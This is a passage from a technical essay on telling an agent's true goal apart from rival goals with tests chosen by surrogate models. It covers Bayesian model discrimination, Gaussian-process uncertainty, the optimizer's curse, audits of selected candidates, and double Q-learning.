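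An inconclusive result is appropriate when two hypotheses make almost the same predictions. A researcher who compares "move right" with "move to the wall" should get one in any level where the wall is on the right. Olofsson and colleagues say that their method avoids overconfidence in this situation, but their figures only partly support this. Of the 63 runs with four models, about 10 ended correctly under Bayes' rule and about 5 rejected the true model, so the method was wrong in about a third of the runs where it reached a conclusion.

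### How a vague hypothesis wins

A hypothesis with a wide predictive distribution loses a little support when behavior is ordinary and gains a lot when it is surprising. Suppose two models both predict 0, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 4. A measurement of exactly 0 favors the model with variance 1 by 2 to 1, while a measurement of 3 favors the model with variance 4 by almost 15 to 1. Any measurement more than 1.36 from the prediction favors the model with variance 4.

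This is correct if both distributions are correct, but a surprise can have other causes. The precise model may be true but have a faulty surrogate that understates the variance, or the true model may be missing from the list. In either case, Bayes' rule shifts probability to the vague model, which also gave the measurement a low probability, just not as low. The chi-squared test has a similar bias. At the usual 1 percent level, it rejects the precise model and keeps the vague one after a measurement of 3.

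A researcher who adds uncertainty to some hypotheses and not to others therefore favors the uncertain ones whenever something unexpected happens. With goals, this can happen by accident, for example if the researcher had enough computation to train a good surrogate for "go left" but not for "go to green".

### When the stated variance is too small

Suppose the true model's surrogate is wrong by 3 units, and a measurement matches the rival's prediction exactly. If the stated variance is 1 for both models, Bayes' rule gives odds of 90 to 1 against the true model. Raising the true model's stated variance to 10 reduces those odds to 5 to 1.

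In *Using Gaussian Processes to Design Dynamic Experiments for Black-Box Model Discrimination*, Olofsson, Schultz and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of understating a different variance, that of the equipment settings. They simulated yeast fermentation with four rival models and used a chi-squared test. When the settings varied a lot but the researchers assumed they varied very little, 16 percent of runs were inconclusive, compared with 4 percent when the assumption was correct. The test never selected a wrong model, and in every inconclusive run it rejected all four.

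The difference is only 4 runs against 1, out of 25 per condition, so it could be chance. Still, it illustrates an advantage of judging each model separately. Bayes' rule always divides a total probability of 1 among the hypotheses on the list, so one of them ends up most probable even if all their predictions are bad. If a test can reject every hypothesis and does, the researcher learns that the predictions or the list may be wrong.

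Their paper also recommends using the original code for the mean predictions when judging the models, so that a poor surrogate does not lead to a good model being rejected. The surrogate variance is then redundant, as *GPdoemd* notes.

### Far from the training runs

A Gaussian process with the kernel above becomes less certain as the input moves away from its training runs. At a distance of several length scales, its mean and variance return to their values before any runs. A neural network that outputs action probabilities has no such mechanism. Many networks have piecewise linear log-odds, so far enough along any straight line the log-odds change at a constant rate. Unless that rate is zero, the probability approaches 0 or 1. For example, if the log-odds are 2x and the training inputs lay between −1 and 1, the network gives a probability of 0.88 at x = 1, the edge of its data, and 0.999999998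 at x = 10. Golan and colleagues' classifiers showed this kind of overconfidence in practice when they confidently detected digits in noise.

The uncertainty of a Gaussian process is only as good as its length scale. Yousefi and colleagues give a formula for the error a researcher actually makes by predicting with the wrong kernel. With one run at distance 1, as before, it gives:

| True length scale | Assumed length scale | Stated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation of the error |
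|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the actual error is typically almost nine times as large as stated. The training runs help to choose the length scale for features that vary among them. If no training room has a mirror, the runs contain no information about how quickly predictions change when one is added, so the stated variance in the mirror room depends on the length scale the researcher assumes. If the room description omits door shape, a room with round doors has a distance of zero from an ordinary room, and the surrogate variance does not rise.

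The search can run into trouble even when the model correctly assigns high variance to uncertain predictions. In the 2021 paper, Olofsson and colleagues found that optimized experiments could drift into regions without training data, where the variance grows large and the optimum is hard to trust. They therefore restricted the search to the area of the training runs and a margin around it. Like the penalties on unfamiliar states, this restriction could exclude useful tests of a goal.

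Gaussian processes also need many runs. The number of runs must grow exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state to keep the training inputs equally dense, and the standard training computation grows with the cube of the number of runs. A researcher could use a Gaussian process for rooms described by a few positions and distances, but it would be impractical for raw images with thousands of pixels.

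### From measurements to actions

An agent's choice between doors is not a number to which a researcher can add a variance. The equivalent step is to average the action probabilities over the values that the reference prediction might have. Suppose a surrogate predicts log-odds of m for "left", and the researcher's uncertainty about them is normal with standard deviation s. The average probability of "left" is then approximately

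1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πs²/8))),

where π is now the number 3.14. With s = 3, a prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.80 and a prediction of 0.05 becomes 0.20.

Including prediction uncertainty in each hypothesis reduces the odds against the agent's true goal from 19 to 1 to about 5 to 1 in the room with the faulty surrogate. Pulling every prediction toward 0.5 had a similar effect, but it also weakened the accurate tests. If the stated uncertainty is larger only where the surrogates are unreliable, the accurate tests keep their strength and move up the ranking.

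Expected information gain can still be high for rooms where predictions are uncertain, as the Box–Hill score can. Suppose exact planning gives "left" a probability of 0.95 under both goals in an unfamiliar room. The surrogate for "go left" is accurate, but the one for "go to green" is so uncertain that its average prediction is 0.5. The expected information gain is then 0.21 bits, although the true value is zero. The room with green doors on both sides does separate the goals a little, but it scores lower, at 0.15 bits.

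With two doors, this effect cannot exceed 0.31 bits, but it grows with the number of actions. With ten doors, if one surrogate is certain of one door and the other gives each door a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.76 bits, higher than the 0.53 bits for the room with the doors swapped. If the agent then takes the door that both goals actually predict, the odds shift by a factor of 10 against the goal with the uncertain surrogate.

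This happens because the method assumes that, when the surrogate is uncertain, a goal is equally likely to lead to any door. Most true gaps are near zero, so it is more reasonable to expect the goals to agree. A researcher could fit a Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0 to the difference in log-odds between two goals, then rank rooms by the size of the mean predicted difference. Far from the reference predictions, this difference returns to 0, which has the same effect as the shrinkage formula derived earlier.

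### Errors in the model itself

Surrogate variance covers the difference between a surrogate and the original model, but the original model may also be wrong about the world. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a separate term for this in 2001. Krishna, Joseph and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Experimental Designs for Model Calibration*, write it as

y = f(x; η) + δ(x) + ε.

Here y is the measurement, f is the computer model with unknown constants η, δ(x) is the model's discrepancy from reality in experiment x, and ε is random noise. Learning about δ requires real measurements, because more runs of the model's code give no information about it.

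For any value of the constants η, some discrepancy function δ makes the predictions fit the data, so measurements alone cannot separate the two. Krishna and colleagues first estimate η as if there were no discrepancy, and add δ only if the fit requires it. They also run some experiments at the inputs that are most informative about η if the model is right, usually with two repetitions each, and spread the rest evenly over the whole range to reveal where the model is wrong. In one example with 13 experiments, they use 8 to estimate the constants and 5 to check the model.

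An agent that wants green but is bad at finding right-hand doors has a discrepancy of this kind, and improving the surrogate would not remove it. If every goal had an unrestricted discrepancy term, every goal would be compatible with every action, and no test could separate them. The researcher has to limit the term, for example by assuming that the agent has the same weaknesses in navigation whatever its goal. Tests in which the goals predict the same action can measure those weaknesses. For example, if a room's only door is green and on the right, both "go to green" and "go left" predict that the agent will go through it.

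## Recomputing the predictions before a test is used

Stating a surrogate's uncertainty makes its errors less misleading but does not correct them. Surrogates can cut 10,000 candidate tests down to a few, for which a researcher can then compute reference predictions. Ma and Zhao, whose preprint supplied the bounds on how over-prediction grows with the number of candidates, give a rule for combining predictions with true evaluations in this way. A true evaluation is whatever the surrogate approximates, such as a laboratory experiment or a full training run.

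### Predictions may propose but not conclude

The rule divides a search into proposal and certification. Proposal means choosing what to try next and training the surrogate, and it can use predictions freely. Certification means deciding which candidates to reject, when to stop and what value to report, and it can use only true evaluations.

Ma and Zhao prove that if the confidence intervals built from true evaluations are valid at the 95 percent level, all certified conclusions are correct with at least 95 percent probability. This holds however bad the surrogate is, although a bad one wastes evaluations. In one of their experiments, a search that used its surrogate's scores without checking them reported 0.43 for a candidate whose true score was 0.34.

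They also show that counting predictions as measurements can lead the program to certify the wrong candidate. Suppose one candidate is worth 0 and the other 1, and the surrogate predicts the reverse. In every round, the program records one prediction per candidate as a measurement. The averages stay wrong while the confidence intervals narrow, so the program soon certifies the worthless candidate without any true evaluations. The proof does not rule out using predictions whose error margins come from true evaluations.

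A researcher also breaks the rule, though less obviously, by using the surrogates' likelihoods to update on the agent's behavior in the mirror room. The agent's action is a real observation, but those likelihoods are unchecked predictions.

### Why a random audit misses the errors

A researcher who checks a surrogate on random candidates must show a very low error rate before trusting it, because selection from N candidates can raise an error rate of p to as much as 1 − (1 − p)^N, as shown earlier. To guarantee a failure rate below 5 percent with N = 1,000, the researcher has to show that p is below about 0.005 percent. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 58,400 random evaluations with no errors.

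The researcher can instead imitate the search by drawing 1,000 candidates, using the surrogate to select one, and evaluating only that one. If 59 such selections in a row are sound, the failure rate is below 5 percent with the same 95 percent confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This reduces the number of evaluations needed by a factor of N.

A random audit can reveal little about how often a model will fail on selected candidates. The ten linear models described earlier had nearly the same error rates on random candidates, even though some failed almost always on selected ones and others almost never.

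Conformal calibration has the same weakness. Ma and Zhao used 120 random evaluations to set a safety margin that should fail 20 percent of the time. It failed at that rate on random candidates, but in the worst of 16 configurations it failed 99 percent of the time on candidates selected from pools of 100. An audit of selected candidates, also using 120 evaluations, gave failure rates of at most 15 percent.

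### The audit step by step

This audit produces a floor, a value that most selected candidates will reach:

1. Fix the surrogate and the method of generating candidates.
2. Generate a new pool of 100 candidates and take the one with the highest prediction.
3. Evaluate that candidate and record its true value.
4. Repeat with new pools until there are 120 true values.
5. Sort them and use the 12th lowest as the floor.

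With at least 95 percent confidence, no more than 20 percent of future selections will fall below this floor. The audited candidates come from the same process as future ones, so their values have the same distribution. If more than 20 percent of selections fell below the floor, the researcher would expect about 24 or more of the 120 audited values to fall below it. Only 11 do, because the floor is the 12th-lowest value, and by a standard bound the probability of so few is at most 5 percent.

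The guarantee holds even when the surrogate is poor, but the floor is then low. If the researcher retrains the surrogate or changes how candidates are generated, the guarantee no longer holds and they have to repeat the audit.

A second audit measures how well the surrogate ranks candidates. Each round compares a selected candidate with a new random one, which takes two true evaluations. The result is the share of rounds in which the random candidate is better by more than a set tolerance.

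### How well the audit tracks performance

Ma and Zhao tested the ranking audit on their three design problems. They fitted 432 surrogates, combining six types of model, three training-set sizes and four random seeds. They trained half of the surrogates on representative candidates and the rest only on the worse half of candidates. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the surrogates matched their ranking by regret, the value lost by picking the candidate the surrogate rates highest out of 100 instead of the best one. R-squared is the share of variance in the true values that the predictions account for.

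| Problem and training data | Audit, many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted-tree settings, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Boosted-tree settings, worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector settings, representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector settings, worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Network architectures, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
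| Network architectures, worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

With many rounds, the audit nearly measures regret directly, so the high correlations in that column are unsurprising. The 120-round column is the fairer comparison, and the audit still does better than R-squared in every row. The experiment code was not public when the preprint appeared, so these figures are hard to check independently.

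### When the surrogate saves evaluations

In the preprint, surrogates reduce the number of true evaluations most when the goal is to find a design in the top 1 percent. Random choice needs about 100 true evaluations to find one. On the architecture problem, a surrogate selected candidates from pools of 100, and 25.3 percent of its selections were in the top 1 percent, so finding one took about 4 evaluations, 25 times fewer.

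This figure leaves out 200 evaluations for training the surrogate and 120 for the audit. If the researcher wants T good designs, the full cost per design is

1/0.253 + 320/T.

At 100 designs, this is about 7 evaluations, a 14-fold reduction. At 25 designs, the reduction is 6-fold, and below about 4 designs, random choice requires fewer evaluations.

The saving depends on new candidates requiring almost no resources to obtain, the surrogate and the source of candidates staying fixed, and the audit giving a high enough floor. The saving is also measured against random choice, and Ma and Zhao acknowledge that a smarter search without a surrogate could close part of the gap.

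Most importantly, the search must aim for a good candidate rather than the best one on a fixed list. If the candidates share no known structure, certifying the best requires a true evaluation of every candidate. On a list of 1,152 settings with noisy measurements, certifying a choice within 5 percent of the best took about 480,000 evaluations. Someone testing an agent's goal usually has the easier task, because any test that clearly separates the goals is good enough.

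### A shortlist for 10 goals

Applied to goals, the rule changes the loop as follows:

1. Use surrogates to predict the behavior for every goal in every candidate test.
2. Put the tests with the highest predicted disagreement on a shortlist.
3. Compute reference predictions for every goal in every shortlisted test.
4. Rank the shortlist by true disagreement or by expected information gain, using only the reference predictions.
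5. Run the agent in the best test and update by Bayes' rule with the same reference predictions.

The third step has to include every goal. If the researcher recomputed predictions for only the two goals that seemed to differ most, the surrogate's errors for the other eight would still enter the update.

With 10 goals and 20 shortlisted tests, this takes 200 reference predictions instead of 100,000. At one minute per prediction, the total time falls from 69 days to 3 hours and 20 minutes. If every prediction needs a training run of 3 million steps, the total falls from 300 billion steps to 600 million. These totals exclude the 100,000 surrogate predictions and the training of the surrogates.

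In the mirror room, recomputation gives "left" a probability of 0.9 under both goals, so the room drops to the bottom of the shortlist. The room that would have moved the odds 19 to 1 against the true goal also drops out. Both reference predictions for that room are 0.95, so running the agent there would not change the odds.

In the earlier example of 1,000 states, 10 of them badly predicted, the state with the highest predicted gap had an average true gap of about 1.1. Choosing by true gap from a shortlist of 20 raises that average to about 3.2. The shortlist contains two or three badly predicted states on average, but it almost always contains the best familiar state too. If 100 states are badly predicted, they fill about 18 of the 20 places, so a longer shortlist is safer.

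### Tests that never reach the shortlist

Recomputing the predictions corrects cases where the surrogates overestimate disagreement. It doesn't recover a useful test for which they predict little disagreement, because that test never reaches the shortlist.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 tests really separate the goals, but the surrogates predict a large gap in only 10 of them. They also wrongly predict a large gap in 99 useless tests. If the order among these 109 tests is random, a shortlist of 20 contains at least one useful test 88 percent of the time. If the surrogates predict a large gap in only one useful test, the chance falls to 20 percent.

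Errors that affect a whole type of room are worse. If the surrogate for "go to green" gets every swapped room wrong, the shortlist contains no swapped rooms, and making it somewhat longer will not help. A shortlist can also fill up with 20 versions of the mirror room that all share one error. Taking the highest-scoring tests from each of several types of room protects against both problems, provided the researcher thinks of the right types.

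If no test on the shortlist is useful, the recomputed disagreements are all small. The researcher then knows that the search failed and can widen it without having run a misleading test.

Showing that no better test was missed takes many more evaluations. For pools of 100 candidates and a failure rate of at most 10 percent, Ma and Zhao calculate that their ranking audit needs at least 5,990 true evaluations, compared with about 250 for a floor. They also prove that no audit design could do much better in the worst case. With 10 goals, 5,990 evaluations require 59,900 reference predictions, which would take about 42 days at one minute each.

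### One set of surrogates selects, another evaluates

A researcher who can't afford even a shortlist could train two sets of surrogates, A and B, on separate data. Set A selects the test, and set B estimates its gap. If x_A is the selected test, t its true gap and e_B the error in B's gap, then

E[d_B(x_A)] = E[t(x_A)] + E[e_B(x_A)] = E[t(x_A)].

If B's errors average zero and do not depend on A's choice, the error term disappears, which removes the optimizer's curse from the estimate. B has to report the signed gap, in the direction A predicted, because errors inflate absolute gaps even without selection.

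van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, introduced this separation to reinforcement learning. Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action and uses the highest estimate for the next state to update the current one. The same noisy numbers therefore select the next action and supply its value. Double Q-learning keeps two tables that learn from separate experience. One selects the action and the other supplies the value.

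van Hasselt compared the algorithms on roulette, with 170 possible bets that nearly all lose about 5 cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at more than $20. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner.

A separate evaluation corrects the estimated gap but doesn't change which state A picks. In the example with 10 badly predicted states, A still usually picks one of them, and its predicted gap averages 4.87. B's estimate for the state A picks averages 0.49, which is correct. But B is also unreliable for the badly predicted states, so its estimate exceeds 3 in about a fifth of cases.

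B's estimate is also lower on average than the gap of the best available test, because A sometimes picks a worse one. Van Hasselt (2013) shows in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that this underestimate can be larger than the overestimate it replaces. The underestimate does not change how to interpret the chosen test, but it could lead a researcher to give up on a search too early.

Using separate sets does not remove errors that A and B share, because when errors are shared, B's error is not independent of A's choice. Suppose 1,000 tests are all useless, and the two sets' predictions have normal errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. A overestimates the test it selects by 3.24σ on average, and B overestimates the same test by 3.24ρσ. At a correlation of 0.56, as among the AI judges discussed earlier, B still overestimates it by 1.8σ. In the room with round doors, all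 the surrogates make the same mistake, so B gives the same wrong prediction as A.

The same limit appears in reinforcement learning. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) describes two value networks that learn from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates. Because the networks are "not entirely independent", some overestimation remains, and the paper's algorithm uses the lower of the two estimates. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reported less overestimation across 57 Atari games than an earlier method that only partially separated selection from evaluation.

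### Retraining on the tests that the search selects

The researcher can also retrain the surrogates on the recomputed predictions for the shortlisted tests, then rank all the candidates again and compute reference predictions for the new shortlist. Selection for error now helps, because the researcher finds the largest overestimates first. Five rounds of 20 tests with 10 goals require 1,000 reference predictions, which take about 17 hours at one minute each.

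*Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar loop to find mazes and Super Mario levels that bring out varied behavior in a fixed agent. A surrogate model predicts how the agent will behave in a new level. The search uses these predictions to build a large collection of promising levels, runs the agent in a sample of them, and retrains the surrogate on the results. The final collection includes only levels in which the agent has been run.

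The frequency of retraining the surrogate made a large difference. One version ran the agent in every level the surrogate proposed, so it used up its simulations in a few rounds. Another ran it in a small sample of those levels, spread across different kinds of predicted behavior, and retrained much more often: about 220 times in the maze experiments, compared with 6 or 7. For Mario, the version with small samples reached a fixed score for quality and variety after about 2,500 simulations. The other version needed about 7,700, more than the 5,800 needed by a search without a surrogate. A further experiment indicated that most of the improvement came from the surrogate repeatedly correcting its own errors rather than from longer training.

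The surrogate was still inaccurate in mazes, where its error in predicting the agent's average path length was about 97 steps on a scale that goes up to 648. Bhatt and colleagues wanted to predict that particular agent, so they could check their surrogate by running it. But running the agent would not check a surrogate for a goal, as the purple room showed.

Ma and Zhao measured how efficiently selection finds errors. They took perfect predictions for 12,000 simulated candidates and inflated some of them. They restored the surrogate's guarantee after 50 to 530 corrections when they started with the highest predictions, but had not restored it after 6,400 when they corrected candidates at random.

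Training a surrogate on its own highest-ranked candidates worked badly when the surrogate started with little knowledge. On a harder simulated problem, this method needed 1,800 true evaluations to reach the same guarantee that training on random candidates reached with 600. Evaluating only candidates with high predictions reveals overestimates but misses underestimates. When tests are chosen by predicted disagreement between goals, each retraining round should therefore include some tests with low predicted disagreement.

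### When there is no exact reference prediction

If a prediction requires training an agent, two runs with different random seeds may produce different behavior. The prediction should include part of this variation, because the agent under test also came from a single training run. The right probability of "left" for a goal is therefore an average over the runs that might have produced that agent.

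A few runs give a poor estimate of this average. Suppose a goal leads to "left" in half of all training runs, and the researcher trains five agents. The estimated probability then has a standard deviation of 0.22. If the same is true for both goals on each of 20 shortlisted tests, every true gap is zero, but the largest estimated signed gap will be about 0.6 by chance.

The optimizer's curse applies again here, and in this case separate evaluation works well against it. After choosing a test from the shortlist, the researcher trains new agents for that test with new seeds and uses only those runs in Bayes' rule. For 10 goals and five runs each, this adds 50 training runs to the 1,000 for the shortlist. The new runs are independent of the choice, so they do not carry over the chance errors that led to the test being chosen.

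The audit can also handle noisy evaluations. Ma and Zhao show that if the errors average zero, lowering the floor by about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise is enough. The permitted failure rate rises from 20 to 25 percent, and the number of rounds stays the same.

Errors that recur in every run are harder to deal with. A planner may always get stuck behind the same wall, or training may never find a distant goal. The recomputed prediction is then only a surrogate that takes more compute, and the proof that conclusions are safe no longer applies. One check is to double the planning or training time for the chosen test. If the predictions change, the researcher should not yet use the test. If they stay the same, the planner may still be stuck, so it also helps to compare it with an exact planner on smaller versions of the room. Where neither check is possible, a simpler test with a smaller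 predicted disagreement may be better, because the researcher can work out by hand what each goal implies.
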